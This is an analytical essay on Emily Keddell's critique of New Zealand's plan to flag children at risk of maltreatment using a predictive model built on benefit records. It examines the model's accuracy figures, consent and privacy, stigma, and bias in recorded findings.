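# Emily Keddell's critique of New Zealand's plan to predict child abuse from benefit data

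## The government's proposal, the model and how the plan was stopped

In October 2012 the New Zealand government announced that it would develop a predictive risk model for child abuse. The model was a statistical formula that would use records government agencies already held to estimate each small child's probability of a later recorded finding of abuse or neglect. A team under Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at the University of Auckland, had built the first version from welfare-benefit and child protection records. Emily Keddell, a social work academic, spent the next few years arguing against the plan, though she did not reject every use of such a model. She has taught at the University of Otago since 2005, is now a professor there, and has a practice background in child protection, residential work with children and family support. She argued that a risk score does not justify overriding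 a family's privacy and consent, that recorded findings are a poor measure of abuse itself, and that the plan aimed to change individual families when the conditions they lived in needed changing.

### How "vulnerable" came to mean "at risk of maltreatment"

The policy began with *The Green Paper for Vulnerable Children*, a New Zealand Government consultation document dated 27 July 2011. Using long-running studies of people born in Christchurch and Dunedin, the government estimated that about 163,000 children, or 15 per cent of all children, were vulnerable. It feared that they would not "thrive, belong or achieve". It listed learning difficulties, poor mental and physical health, addiction, crime, prison and unemployment as outcomes for the worst placed among them. It gave abuse and neglect as one source of such outcomes, along with poverty, disability and parents' mental illness.

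The Green Paper did not mention a predictive model. In it, the government asked how much monitoring of vulnerable children people would allow and what information professionals should share, and conceded that accurate targeting "is hard to do". *Not on My Watch!* (Ballantyne, 2021), a thesis on the episode, points to evidence that the Ministry of Social Development had been working on prediction since at least 2010. If so, the public made nearly 10,000 submissions without knowing of the idea that would dominate the debate a year later. Patrick Kelly, a child protection specialist who had taken part in a government forum on child abuse in 2009, told the NZ Herald that the model came "completely out of left field".

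The New Zealand Government released *The White Paper for Vulnerable Children* on 11 October 2012, and by then it had narrowed its focus. The paper still defined vulnerable children broadly, including those with unmet emotional, developmental and cultural needs, but the government chose which children to serve on the basis of abuse and neglect alone. The second volume, which holds the detailed reasoning, names two target groups: children already under state protection because of significant maltreatment, and children outside that system whom officials identify as at risk of such maltreatment. Together these groups came to about 20,000 to 30,000 children and families a year, and the government expected close to half of the children or their caregivers to be Māori. Officials based these estimates partly on the risk modelling, so the model helped set the scale of the policy before anyone had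 studied whether it was fit for use.

Lucy Sandford-Reed, chief executive of the Social Workers Association, had welcomed the Green Paper as a look at whether children had the health care, schooling and housing they needed. She told the NZ Herald that the White Paper had narrowed the focus to a small group of "hard-end families where abuse is highly likely", which she found "quite surprising and disappointing". The narrower target suited a statistical model, which has to be trained on recorded events. Child protection files supplied such events, whereas no database recorded a child's failure to thrive.

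The government had reasons for wanting to find children at risk of abuse earlier. Child, Youth and Family, then the child protection agency, received 152,800 notifications (reports of concern about a child) in the year to June 2012. The number had more than doubled since 2007, and three in five notifications led to no further action. Inquiries into notorious cases, including the deaths of the baby Kahui twins, also repeatedly raised the question of whether people who suspected abuse were passing on what they knew.

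The government proposed a Vulnerable Kids Information System, which would combine existing databases' records on a child and the child's caregivers once the child had crossed a threshold of concern. Teachers, doctors and social workers could then read the combined record and add to it, with different levels of access for different roles. The threshold was meant to avoid the problems of ContactPoint, a database of all children that Britain had closed in 2010 amid worries about security and unreliable entries.

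A child could enter the system in two ways. A member of the public or a professional could ring a new Child Protect line with a concern, or the predictive risk model could use government records to flag a child. If the model flagged a child, the ministry would pass the family's contact details to a local Children's Team, a group of professionals from several services, for a full assessment. Most of the controversy concerned this second route, which did not require anyone to have noticed a problem.

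The New Zealand Government made the model subject to a feasibility study and trials in pilot sites. It promised that a skilled professional would assess every child the model flagged, and said that scores below the threshold would never be recorded. It left the question of parental consent to the scoring for the feasibility study.

### How the 2012 model worked

In *Vulnerable Children*, Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012) set out to predict whether a child under two would have a substantiation by the age of five. A substantiation is a social worker's recorded finding, after investigation, that emotional, physical or sexual abuse or neglect occurred. The model therefore predicts recorded findings of abuse or neglect, a narrower category than abuse or neglect itself.

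The ministry supplied an 80 per cent sample of linked benefit and child protection records, with names and other identifying details removed. It covered 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started a benefit spell before the child turned two. A benefit spell is a period when a caregiver's welfare benefit includes the child. A new one starts when the child joins or rejoins a benefit, when the type of benefit changes, or when the caregivers change, such as when a new partner joins the claim. The sample held 103,397 spells, and the model calculated a new risk score at the start of each. A child's score could therefore jump if the mother's new partner had a history of neglect. However, 56 per cent of the children had only one spell, and for most of them the first began at or before birth.

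The team constructed 224 candidate variables from the records. Some described the child's own history with Child, Youth and Family, and some described the histories of siblings and other children who had been in the same caregivers' care. Others covered the household, including the caregivers' ages and school qualifications, whether there were one or two caregivers, and the gaps between births. The team also used the caregivers' own childhood records. In an example the developers gave, a child's score could rise because a caregiver's partner had been maltreated as a child.

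A probit regression turned these facts into a probability. The method gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

probability of a substantiation by age five = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃₂x₁₃₂)

Here each x is a fact about the child or family, each b is its weight, and Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression was "stepwise", meaning that the software automatically discarded variables that added too little to the prediction or duplicated others, until 132 remained.

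Vaithianathan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that list. A different selection technique might have kept a different set. The weights show which facts help to separate high-risk spells from low-risk ones, but the team does not claim that those facts cause abuse. They left the weights out of the report, partly because they feared that readers would interpret them crudely in the light of existing prejudices. That worry is reasonable, but the omission also meant that readers could not see what raised a family's score.

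The researchers split the sample at random, estimated the formula's weights on 70 per cent of it and tested the predictions on the remaining 30 per cent. This is a standard way to check that a formula does not only fit the data used to build it. The test showed that the formula worked on children whose data had not been used to estimate the weights, but both parts of the sample came from the same birth years and the same period of child protection practice. It did not show whether the formula would work on babies born a decade later, which the study that the minister later stopped would have tested.

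The main result was an area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve of 76 per cent. The curve shows how, as the cut-off for "high risk" is lowered, the share of children with a later substantiation whom the model identifies changes against the share of other children it also flags. An area of 76 per cent means that if one child who went on to have a substantiation and one who did not were picked at random, the model would give the first child the higher score about 76 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure, and a perfect model would score 100 per cent.

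The developers called this "fair, approaching good" and compared it to mammography for women without symptoms of breast cancer. The comparison applies only to how well each test ranks people. The share of flagged children who will have a finding also depends on the cut-off and on how common findings are. Among children whose first spell scored in the top tenth, it was about 48 per cent. Accuracy also varied with the kind of harm. When each type had its own formula, the area under the curve was 79 per cent for neglect, 75 for emotional abuse and 68 for physical or sexual abuse. The method was therefore least accurate for the kind of case closest to the deaths and injuries that had led the public to demand action.

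The model covered only families on benefits. About a third of all children had contact with the benefit system before the age of two, but they accounted for 83 per cent of the children with substantiated maltreatment by the age of five. The restriction meant that only poorer families would be scored. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that this tied benefit status to suspicion of maltreatment, and they recommended work on extending the scoring to every child.

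They also asked for a full ethical evaluation before any implementation. They pointed out that being "at risk" carries little shame in most of medicine, whereas a label of likely maltreatment stigmatises a family, and that families would normally not know they were being assessed. They wrote that "mandatory or imposed interventions should not be considered" as a general response to predicted risk. They had in mind an offer of voluntary help, such as the American Nurse Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit first-time mothers on low incomes. They left open what an agency should do if a high-scoring family refused. The NZ Herald reported that under the White Paper's plan for the Children's Teams, parents would be told that refusing to take part might lead to a referral to Child, Youth and Family, which makes it difficult to call the offer voluntary.

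### The study that the minister stopped

After the White Paper, the ministry's own researchers rebuilt the model to cover all newborns. According to Ballantyne, they linked benefit and child protection data to birth registrations, health records and criminal sentences. The researchers had considerable problems matching records across databases. Their findings broadly favoured the model but were more cautious than those of 2012. The ministry also commissioned ethical reviews. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, the conclusion was that appropriate implementation could significantly reduce the ethical concerns or that the potential benefits plausibly outweighed them.

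These reviews were not wholly independent, though outside experts peer-reviewed both. Tim Dare, the philosopher who wrote the main one, had been the ethicist on Vaithianathan's 2012 team. Three of the six people who wrote a second review, on issues for Māori, also came from that team, including Vaithianathan.

In November 2014 the ministry applied to a health and disability ethics committee for permission to run the model on live births. *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, McLean's Otago Daily Times report on documents released under the Official Information Act, describes the design. Researchers would score all the roughly 60,000 babies born in 2015, link new data on them and their families every week or fortnight, and check after two years how many of the high scorers had come to the attention of the authorities. They would also ask some district health boards to list the infants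 whose parents their staff would consider for intensive preventive help. Comparing those lists with the model's would show whether the model found children whom professionals missed. The ministry wanted the committee to hear the application in secret.

It had commissioned two academics to give the committee differing views, and they did. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wrote that the whole study should stop. He thought the ability to "marginally better predict which children will suffer child abuse" was of little value when the causes centred on poverty and its symptoms, and he called the project largely an "excuse for inaction". He argued that because much abuse goes undetected, the model would at best reaffirm what Child, Youth and Family already knew or was already biased towards, and might draw attention away from communities with the means to hide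 abuse or fight the agency. Even the narrowest preventive programmes helped children and parents in other ways, he added, so rationing them by risk of abuse made little sense. He thought the study's design was excellent but regretted the effort that had gone into it.

Aron Shlonsky, professor of evidence-informed practice at the University of Melbourne, found the proposal "very compelling". He thought prediction from large databases was inevitable and that the useful question was how to employ it. In his view, a score could reduce individual bias in risk assessment and free staff to concentrate on good assessments and effective services, which mattered most where money was short. But he warned that successful targeting might lead to cuts in universal services, those offered to every family, which he called a "grave unintended consequence". He added that prediction would be in vain unless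 effective help followed. He also advised testing each type of maltreatment separately, since each might have its own causes. Vaithianathan and colleagues had done a version of this in 2012 and saw little immediate value in running separate models, because the general score identified the high-risk children for each type nearly as well, though this result doesn't show whether the types have different causes.

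The two reviewers disagreed more about the effects of using the statistics than about the statistics themselves. Pierse expected better prediction to replace action on poverty, while Shlonsky thought it could improve services if someone funded them.

Anne Tolley became Minister for Social Development after the election of September 2014. She wrote on the briefing paper, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats." The ministry withdrew the application on her direction shortly after lodging it, so the committee never had to decide. The public did not learn of this until July 2015.

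McLean reports that she objected because the study would observe "potentially vulnerable infants" for two years as they passed through health and family support services, without taking any preventive action. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2021), who interviewed her for their teaching case *Governing by Algorithm?*, write that she thought the ministry was proposing to withhold services from children at high risk, which it was not. The Ministry of Social Development maintained that Child, Youth and Family and the police would have acted on notifications throughout and that every child would have had the full range of support. Dare made the same point in the press and complained of "inflammatory rhetoric".

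The ministry had the stronger argument about the withholding of services. But a milder form of the minister's complaint, acknowledged in the ethics application, still holds. Researchers would identify babies as high risk, and the study would offer no routine response to that risk. The design more or less required this, because acting on a family's score could spoil the test. Extra help might prevent the finding that the model had predicted, while closer monitoring might lead to a finding that would not otherwise have been made.

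Tolley's recorded objection in 2014 was to scoring children and then failing to act on the score, whereas Keddell objected to the scoring itself and to what the state might do to families because of it. The two positions lead to the same decision about this study, but to nearly opposite views of a working system in which every high score brings a visit. Some of Tolley's other remarks were closer to Keddell's position. Ballantyne's analysis of the press coverage of July 2015 attributes to Tolley the view that screening all newborns would bring unnecessary state intervention in family life. In 2021 Tolley told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that she had doubted whether the public would accept the tool, and that she could not picture officials knocking on a door to announce that a family had "a propensity for violence".

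Accounts differ on how much she halted. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin write that she stopped both parts of the ministry's work, the study of newborns and the preparation for using scores at intake, where social workers decide what to do about a notification. But Ballantyne writes that she let a smaller test of intake decisions proceed. According to McLean, it would use about 20 anonymised past cases. One group of intake social workers would see each case with the model's score and be trained to use it, a second group would see the cases without scores, and the ministry would compare both groups' decisions with the consensus of an expert panel. The test was to cost up to $100,000 and finish in early 2016.

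This was a much more modest use of prediction. In December 2014 the ministry had advised Tolley that any live system in the agency's contact centre would work by "ask and answer", combining a child's records only after somebody had reported a concern and an intake social worker had asked for the information. The system would not produce a list of high-scoring children whom nobody had reported.

Vaithianathan objected to the retreat in a Radio New Zealand interview in May 2015, before the cancellation was public. She said she was "just frustrated", because the sooner services began working with families, the less the accumulating risks would shape a child's future. Dorothy Adams, a senior manager at the ministry, said on the same programme that the ministry did not feel ready to use the tool for prediction and first had to understand how front-line staff would work with the scores. The Re-Imagining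 Social Work blog's notice of the interview, *Children at risk and the ethics of predictive risk assessment*, includes the word "unethical", but it is slightly unclear whether Vaithianathan was condemning the ministry's decision or reporting its verdict on the tool. Her complaint has some force on its own terms, because a model that could flag most high-risk children at birth loses much of its purpose if it can be used only after a notification.

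Keddell's interventions ran alongside these events:

- August 2012: an article in the Otago Daily Times, two months before the White Paper.
- 2014: online publication of her journal article on the ethics of predictive risk modelling, in whose title she asks whether the method prevents child abuse or is a "neo-liberal tool". It appeared in print in 2015.
- 2015: writing on the blog Reimagining Social Work in Aotearoa, whose collective she had helped to found.
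- 2016: an article in the journal Policy Quarterly.

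## Whether a risk score justifies overriding privacy and consent

Keddell made her argument about rights most directly in a June 2015 post on the blog Reimagining Social Work. A mother who applies for a benefit tells the welfare office about her partner, her address and her children because she needs the money. The predictive risk model would reuse those details to estimate her child's risk of abuse. Keddell assumes that everyone has equal rights, and that the state normally restricts a person's rights only after they have committed a crime or harmed someone. A high score comes before any such harm, and often no harm follows. The state therefore needs another justification for overriding the mother's privacy, and Keddell argues that a score can't provide one because it is only a probability.

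Keddell thinks the harm would go beyond lost privacy. If officials may treat "high risk" families in ways they may not treat others, the state has created a category of people with "a lesser level of rights", and those people won't know what they have given up. She draws on the writer Dan McQuillan, who describes "algorithmic states of exception" in which a prediction of harm becomes a reason to suspend some people's ordinary protections. McQuillan also argues that this kind of data mining confuses correlation with causation. The point about unequal rights doesn't depend on that criticism, which doesn't really apply to the New Zealand model. Its developers said their variables shouldn't be read as causes, and a forecast can be useful without identifying causes.

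Keddell asks whether giving up privacy is "a fair trade" for the protection of children, and says the answer depends on how accurate the model is and how well the services work.

### Consent, and harm that has not happened

Keddell argues that parents asked for consent at the benefit office could not give it freely, because a parent who depends on the payment can hardly refuse. The philosopher Tim Dare reached a fairly similar view in his ethical review for the ministry, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013). He examined the privacy statement on the benefit application form, which tells applicants that the ministry collects their information partly for the "care and protection needs of children". One might therefore say that applicants have already agreed.

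Dare saw two problems with treating the benefit application form as consent. The first is that applicants need essential support and are "hardly in a position to haggle". He offered the reply that people often choose reluctantly from poor options and that disregarding their choices would be paternalistic. That reply seems weak here, since the agency that sets the terms also controls the income the family lives on. The second problem is that applicants may not know what they are agreeing to. When a referee asked whether they would understand that the ministry could use the form to classify them as high risk for child maltreatment, Dare thought they probably would not. He was less sure that they would object if somebody explained that few officials would see the scores and that any help would be optional. But guessing that people would accept something is different from getting their consent.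 A model covering all births would also use birth registrations, which the law requires parents to make. Dare concluded that the ministry should not put much weight on the form.

His defence of the model therefore depends on overriding privacy without consent. He argues that rights cannot settle the matter because a parent's right to privacy conflicts with a child's right to protection, so somebody has to weigh one against the other. He cites feminist writers who point out that the privacy of the home has long shielded domestic abuse. He also notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act lets the Privacy Commissioner authorise an otherwise unlawful use of data when the public interest substantially outweighs the intrusion.

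Dare draws on John Stuart Mill, who held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill allowed governments to take precautions before a crime, but warned that they abuse the power to prevent more easily than the power to punish. Dare infers that the state may act on a risk of harm but must use the least intrusive means that will work. For this model, he recommended offering families help they could decline.

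This is a good answer to Keddell's premise as she states it. Social workers already act on risk, and few people would want them to wait for an injury. But they usually act because someone has reported something about a particular child, and the real disagreement is over whether a statistical score can replace such a report. Dare is not entirely consistent about this. He compares using the data to the exceptions that let doctors and social workers break a confidence. When a referee objected that those exceptions are for emergencies, he replied that "credible risks to identifiable children" might be enough. Elsewhere he warns that the media could wrongly suggest that scores are "individual, rather than population based". If a score describes a group, it is hard to see how it alone could establish a credible risk to one child.

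Dare also concedes part of the claim about unequal rights. He distinguishes confidentiality, which concerns passing on information, from privacy, which concerns intrusion. Someone who peers into a bedroom invades the occupant's privacy even if he tells no one what he saw. Limiting who sees the scores therefore does not remove every wrong, and Dare accepts that scored families might plausibly feel that the state gives their privacy less weight than other people's. He thinks careful management and the possible benefit to children can justify this.

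Three outside referees approved of Dare's ethical review. Archard (2013), in *Referee's Report*, found its conclusion warranted "on the grounds the ethical review limits itself to considering". Downie, in *Downie Review*, called the work adequate and comprehensive, and Oakley (2013), in *Referee report on Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, thought Dare's arguments supported his recommendations well. However, according to Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, the Predictive Modelling Working Group set aside scoring at birth in 2014 because the group lacked "sufficient certainty" that the potential benefits outweighed the significant risks.

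The timing of the score changes the argument a good deal. Dare (2019), in *Ethical Analysis*, describes a later tool that Vaithianathan's team built for Allegheny County in the United States. That tool produces a score when someone phones in an allegation of maltreatment, not when a child is born. The county still reuses families' data, and the allegation may be false, but it gives the county a reason, independent of the model, to look at that particular family.

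### What the hit rates show

Dare assumed, without checking, that the developers' claims about accuracy were right, and weighed the ethics on that basis. Vaithianathan and colleagues had estimated the results of offering a service for one year to every child whose first benefit spell scored above a cut-off. About 20,000 children under two start a first spell each year. With the cut-off at the top risk decile, 1,425 children would receive an offer. Of these, 681 would have a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five, and the other 744 would be false positives. The model's positive predictive value, or hit rate, is the share of flagged children who later have such a finding, here 48 per cent.

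With a lower cut-off, the agency would identify more of the children who have a later finding, but would also flag more who don't. If it offered the service to children in the top two deciles, it would reach 3,284 children, of whom 1,211 would have a later finding and 2,073 would not. The hit rate falls to 37 per cent because the ninth decile adds 530 children with a later finding and 1,329 without one.

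The model's sensitivity, the share of all New Zealand children with a finding by age five whom it had flagged, is also 37 per cent. Both the hit rate and sensitivity start with the 1,211 flagged children who had findings. The hit rate divides that number by the 3,284 children the model flagged, and sensitivity divides it by all the children with findings, roughly 3,400 a year. The two percentages match only because the top two deciles happen to contain about as many children as have findings. At the top decile alone, the hit rate is 48 per cent and the sensitivity is 21 per cent.

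In the 2015 post, Keddell objected to calling such a model accurate. She wrote that you would not use that word for a plane with a 48 per cent chance of reaching its destination. Her objection to the word is reasonable. The developers' phrase "fair, approaching good" described how well the model ranked children. A member of the public who hears that a model is accurate will probably assume that it is usually right about the people it picks out, but in the top decile it is wrong slightly more often than it is right.

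But the comparison leaves out the base rate, or how common findings are overall. Almost every plane arrives, so a 48 per cent chance of arriving would be a disaster. Among children on a benefit before the age of two, about 13 per cent have a finding by age five. A group in which 48 per cent have one is at more than three times the average risk, which is useful to anyone deciding where to offer help. Counting correct predictions would also be a poor test, because a useless formula that predicted no finding for any of these children would be right about 87 per cent of the time.

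The base rate supports using the model to sort children into groups, but it is a much weaker answer to the argument about rights. A parent whose privacy the state has overridden can still say that her child was more likely than not to have no finding of maltreatment. Even a hit rate above 50 per cent might not be enough, because, as Dare himself points out, civil courts act on the balance of probabilities only when deciding whether a wrong has already occurred.

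The harm from errors also depends on what happens to the families flagged. Dare compares the model to the blood test for prostate cancer, where about three-quarters of positive results are wrong and a positive result can lead to a painful and risky biopsy. An unnecessary offer of home visits does far less harm, and might help a family that was struggling anyway. This is a reasonable reply to the plane comparison, in which every error is a catastrophe, but it works only if families can safely refuse, which the White Paper's plan did not guarantee.

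Keddell and Dare both made mistakes with some of the numbers. In a footnote to the 2015 post, Keddell describes the top decile as 1,425 people, or 2.5 per cent of the 57,986 babies in the study. But 1,425 is an estimate for one year, and the sample of 57,986 covers three and a half years of births. The correct share is about 7 per cent of the children on a benefit, so she understated how many families the model would flag, although her 48 per cent is right. Dare gives the top two deciles a "false positive rate of 63%", but that is the share of flagged children who have no finding. He defines the false positive rate in a footnote as the share of children without a finding whom the model flags, which is about 12 per cent among children on a benefit.

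### The ministry's second model

*The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) describes the ministry's model for all newborns. The model would score any child who had a birth registration or was included in a caregiver's benefit by three months of age, about 94 per cent of newborns. The researchers used children born from 2007 to 2010 and built a separate formula for each birth year, using logistic regression, which is similar to the earlier probit method. Each formula predicted whether a child would have a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age two, rather than five, so that the researchers could train it on recent records. Because these findings are rare in the whole population, they trained each formula on samples that included every child with a finding and only some of the others.

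The model's developers mostly counted only the last five years of a family's history, to allow for problems the family had since resolved, but they made an exception for the parents' own childhoods. A mother's child protection record from when she was a girl could raise her baby's score, however old the record was. This is one of the harder uses of private data to defend, since the record may describe something that other people did to her.

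To test the approach, the team applied the formula for 2010 births to children born in 2007 and compared the scores with findings up to age five. The table compares the results with those of the first model, whose figures are yearly estimates. In each row, "sensitivity" refers to all children with findings, whether or not they were on a benefit.

| Model and cut-off | Share of all children | Children flagged | Later finding | No finding | Hit rate | Sensitivity |
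|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, top decile | 2% | 1,425 | 681 | 744 | 48% | 21% |
| First model, top two deciles | 5% | 3,284 | 1,211 | 2,073 | 37% | 37% |
| Second model, top 2% | 2% | 1,245 | 460 | 785 | 37% | 15.3% |
| Second model, top 5% | 5% | 3,114 | 951 | 2,163 | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Second model, top 10% | 10% | 6,227 | 1,585 | 4,642 | 25.5% | 52.7% |

In her 2016 article, Keddell gives the second model's hit rate in the top 5 per cent as 31.6 per cent. That figure is the model's sensitivity, and the hit rate is 30.5 per cent. The mistake is understandable and makes little difference, because this cut-off flags about as many children as have findings, so the two rates are close.

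Her comparison between the models is more misleading. She compares the first model's hit rate of 48 per cent in its top decile with the second model's 25.5 per cent. But the first model ranked only benefit spells, so its top decile contained about 2 per cent of all children, while the second model's contained about 10 per cent. When both models flag the top 2 per cent of children, the hit rate is 48 per cent for the first and 37 per cent for the second. At the top 5 per cent, the rates are 37 and 30.5 per cent.

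Much of that smaller fall may come from how the ministry matched its records. New Zealand has no single identity number across agencies, so the researchers matched people by name and date of birth. Their strict rules missed some true matches and therefore some findings of abuse. The 2012 team had matched records more loosely. When the ministry's researchers tried looser rules on the 3,000 highest-scoring children, the hit rate rose from 30.7 to 37.2 per cent, almost exactly the first model's figure for a similar share of children.

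Looser matching creates its own privacy problem. In a manual check of 176 parents and caregivers, the looser rules had attached another person's information to four of them. A family could then receive a visit because of a stranger's history. Of the 3,000 highest-scoring children under the strict rules, 403 dropped out of the top 3,000 under the looser ones. The researchers recommended that staff review the matches before anyone used a child's details.

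Some of the results count against Keddell's premise that nothing has happened yet. Of the 3,000 children with the highest scores, 60 per cent were in families where other children had already had contact with care and protection services. The state would have had some reason for concern about many of these families without the model, although earlier contact does not prove abuse and nothing certain about the new baby can be inferred from it. Her argument is strongest for the remaining 40 per cent.

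### Moko and the rare, severe case

The public case for overriding privacy relied heavily on the deaths of children. After a child named Moko was killed, a reader of the Re-Imagining Social Work blog suggested that the country should reconsider the risk tool. Keddell replied that a model would probably not have identified him. Deaths are so rare that it is difficult to build a model to predict them. Moko was also in an informal care arrangement, so the relevant score would have been his carers', and nobody in authority knew of the arrangement until late. Nobody seems to have known that one of the adults was living at the address. The other had been in contact with Child, Youth and Family about a notification concerning Moko's mother, and the agency appears to have considered her a safe carer. Her score might have been "misleadingly low".

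Keddell said "probably" because she did not know every fact about the family. Her reasoning fits how the model worked, since a change of caregiver could trigger a new score only if it appeared in the benefit records. It also fits the ministry's own results. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* reports that no workable model could be built for findings of physical abuse or for hospital admissions caused by maltreatment, because these were too rare and the predictions too poor. The case weakens the argument that families should give up their privacy so that the state can prevent such deaths, although one case cannot show that a model does worse than people on average, and here people missed the danger too.

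### Stigma and trust

Keddell objects that the label "high risk" presents some parents as a different kind of person. In the 2015 post she compares the idea to a hidden gene, an innate tendency to abuse children that will eventually show itself unless somebody intervenes. Dare cited a poll that had found that beneficiaries suffered more discrimination than any other group in New Zealand. He accepted that the model could reinforce this, and that it might even contribute to maltreatment by putting more pressure on families and isolating them further. He also thought that policymakers had to count the harm of stigma even when the stigma rests on other people's prejudice.

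Experts elsewhere had disagreed about whether that harm ruled out screening. The ministry's researchers found that a Canadian task force had recommended against screening for child maltreatment because it produced many false positives and labelling parents as potential abusers did damage. An American task force thought there was too little evidence to recommend for or against it. In a European review, Browne and Chou judged it unethical to label families "high risk" with the tools then available, but accepted screening that marked them as "high priority for services". The kinder label would probably help, though the benefit might not last long once people knew how families got on the list.

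Keddell also worried that scoring would damage the trust between social workers and the families they need to help. Dare shared some of this concern, noting that many flagged families would have no current relationship with a professional and that nurses who screen for maltreatment can come to seem more like police than helpers. A worker who knows a family is in the highest-scoring tenth may also read ordinary difficulties as signs of danger, although Dare thought a score might equally correct a worker's prejudices.

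His main remedies were to let only senior, trained staff see the scores and to make visits to high-risk families look as much as possible like visits to anyone else. These steps would reduce stigma from neighbours and other agencies, but they would do less for trust and could damage it. Parents who aren't told about the score would have to decide whether to accept help without knowing why the state has offered it, and they may find out later. Telling them would mean starting the conversation with a prediction that their child will be abused or neglected.

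## Recorded findings as a stand-in for abuse

The model predicted only recorded findings of abuse, and Keddell argues, mainly in her 2016 article, that such findings measure abuse badly. She argues that a predictive model needs an outcome that people can establish accurately, such as whether someone has cancer or dies within five years. Extreme cases of abuse are easy to recognise, but others are hard to define. Abuse also enters the records only if somebody notifies the agency and a social worker then substantiates the report. Many abused children are missed at one of these steps, and Keddell argues that some are more likely to be missed than others.

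### Who comes to the agency's notice

In her 2015 post for Reimagining Social Work, Keddell calls the first problem "visibility bias". Officials and services can report only the families they see. A mother on a benefit whose children's school is in a poor area and has its own social worker meets far more people likely to notify the agency than a better-off mother does. Keddell expects this bias to over-identify poor people, and therefore Māori, Pasifika people and women, who are more likely to be poor. She accepts that poverty raises the risk of abuse by putting parents under strain, but argues that the records make the difference between poor and better-off families look larger than it is.

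Nobody knows by how much, because New Zealand has no national study of how common abuse is, reported or not. The American evidence is mixed. Keddell cites a comparison by Mumpower in which reporting was less accurate for black children, who were more often reported without a finding following and more often missed when they were being abused. The ministry's researchers cited American studies that attributed most of black children's higher contact with the system to real differences in maltreatment, and traced those differences to poverty.

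The ministry left ethnicity out of its second model, which covered all newborns. Figures from *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* show that Māori children still made up a larger share of the model's highest scorers than of the children with recorded findings.

| Group | Share of all children | Share of children with a finding by age two | Share of the 3,000 highest scorers |
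|---|---|---|---|
| Māori (where ethnicity is known) | 28.4% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| On a benefit by three months of age | 23.2% | 79.0% | 92.3% |
| Has a single parent | 24.6% | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| Other children in the family have a recent child protection history | 4.8% | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| Parent or caregiver has a child protection history from childhood | 9.8% | 43.2% | 57.2% |

The rise between the last two columns could happen even if the records were fair. Any fact that raises scores will be especially common among the highest scores, and the researchers found that the formula worked best where a family had a history with the agencies. The rise between the first two columns raises a larger question, because biased reporting and real differences in risk are mixed together there.

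Mothers were more exposed than fathers because a mother's own history could raise her child's score, while a father's history usually didn't count if he lived elsewhere. *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013) reports that the caregiver had a partner in only 29 per cent of the benefit spells used for the first model.

In reply to the charge of racial bias, the developers said they left ethnicity out because they worried about stereotyping. Vaithianathan and colleagues also report that it had "very little influence on the performance of the model", and the ministry found much the same. These findings are compatible with Keddell's claim, because time on a benefit and a parent's childhood record already carry much of the information that ethnicity would add. "Performance" also means agreement with recorded findings, so a test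 of performance cannot detect bias in the findings themselves.

Suppose adults abuse 100 children in each of two groups of 1,000, but social workers record 60 of the cases in the first group and 30 in the second. If other facts in the data distinguish the groups, a formula trained on these records will rate the first group as about twice as risky, whether or not it includes ethnicity. The formula will then appear accurate when tested against the same records.

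As a correction, the ministry's researchers tried building separate formulas for Māori children and for all others, then taking the highest scorers from each in proportion to that group's share of findings. The hit rate fell only slightly, from 30.7 to 30.1 per cent. But the correction relies on each group's recorded share being right, which Keddell disputes.

### Who receives a finding

In 2014 Child, Youth and Family received 146,657 notifications and made 19,623 findings of abuse or neglect, or about 13 findings for every 100 notifications. The agency closed many notifications without an investigation, and others may have involved real harm but too little evidence for a finding, so those that led to no finding were not necessarily false alarms. Only 30 per cent of the findings were for physical or sexual abuse. The rest were for emotional abuse or neglect, which are harder to define.

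The number of findings can also change when procedures change. According to *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children*, findings of emotional abuse rose after the police began notifying the agency about every child present at a family violence incident, then levelled off after another change in July 2010. Keddell reports that findings of emotional abuse later fell from 7,992 in the nine months to March 2014 to 6,326 in the same months a year later, and findings of neglect fell from 3,510 to 2,695. Notifications stayed steady, as did findings of other kinds of abuse. She infers that social workers had started to use different criteria for the vaguest categories, which seems likely.

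She also found that the share of notifications leading to a finding varied widely between offices, from 16.2 per cent in Timaru to 54.1 per cent in Taumarunui in 2014. Since even the lowest figure is above the national 13 per cent, the office figures must use a narrower count of notifications, probably those that the agency judged to need further action. Keddell's regional figures do use that narrower count. They range from 26 per cent in Canterbury to 50 per cent in Midlands, and had hardly changed since 2010. She takes this stability as a sign that thresholds differ locally, but lasting differences in local need would produce the same pattern.

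Some of her other figures suggest that the range between offices overstates the inconsistency. In Wairoa, people notified the agency about 11.3 per cent of all children, and 18 per cent of those notifications led to a finding. In Ōtara, the figures were 4.7 per cent and 45.3 per cent. Both places had findings for about 2 per cent of their children. The low share of notifications that led to findings in Wairoa may only mean that people there reported more minor worries.

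To show that social workers judge the same case differently, a researcher has to hold the case constant. In *Reasoning and bias*, Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky (2015) did this by taking low-, ambiguous- and high-risk case descriptions from real welfare files and editing them so that the family was either poor or better off and belonged to either the majority or a minority. Then 105 child welfare workers in Israel rated the risk to the child and said whether they would recommend removing the child from home.

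Nobody recommended removal in the low-risk cases. In the ambiguous cases, Keddell reports, workers recommended it for 20.4 per cent of children from poor families and 3.3 per cent of the others. In the high-risk cases the figures were 87 and 26 per cent. Workers were also more likely to recommend removing minority children. The gap between rich and poor in the high-risk cases remained after Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky allowed for how dangerous each worker thought the situation was.

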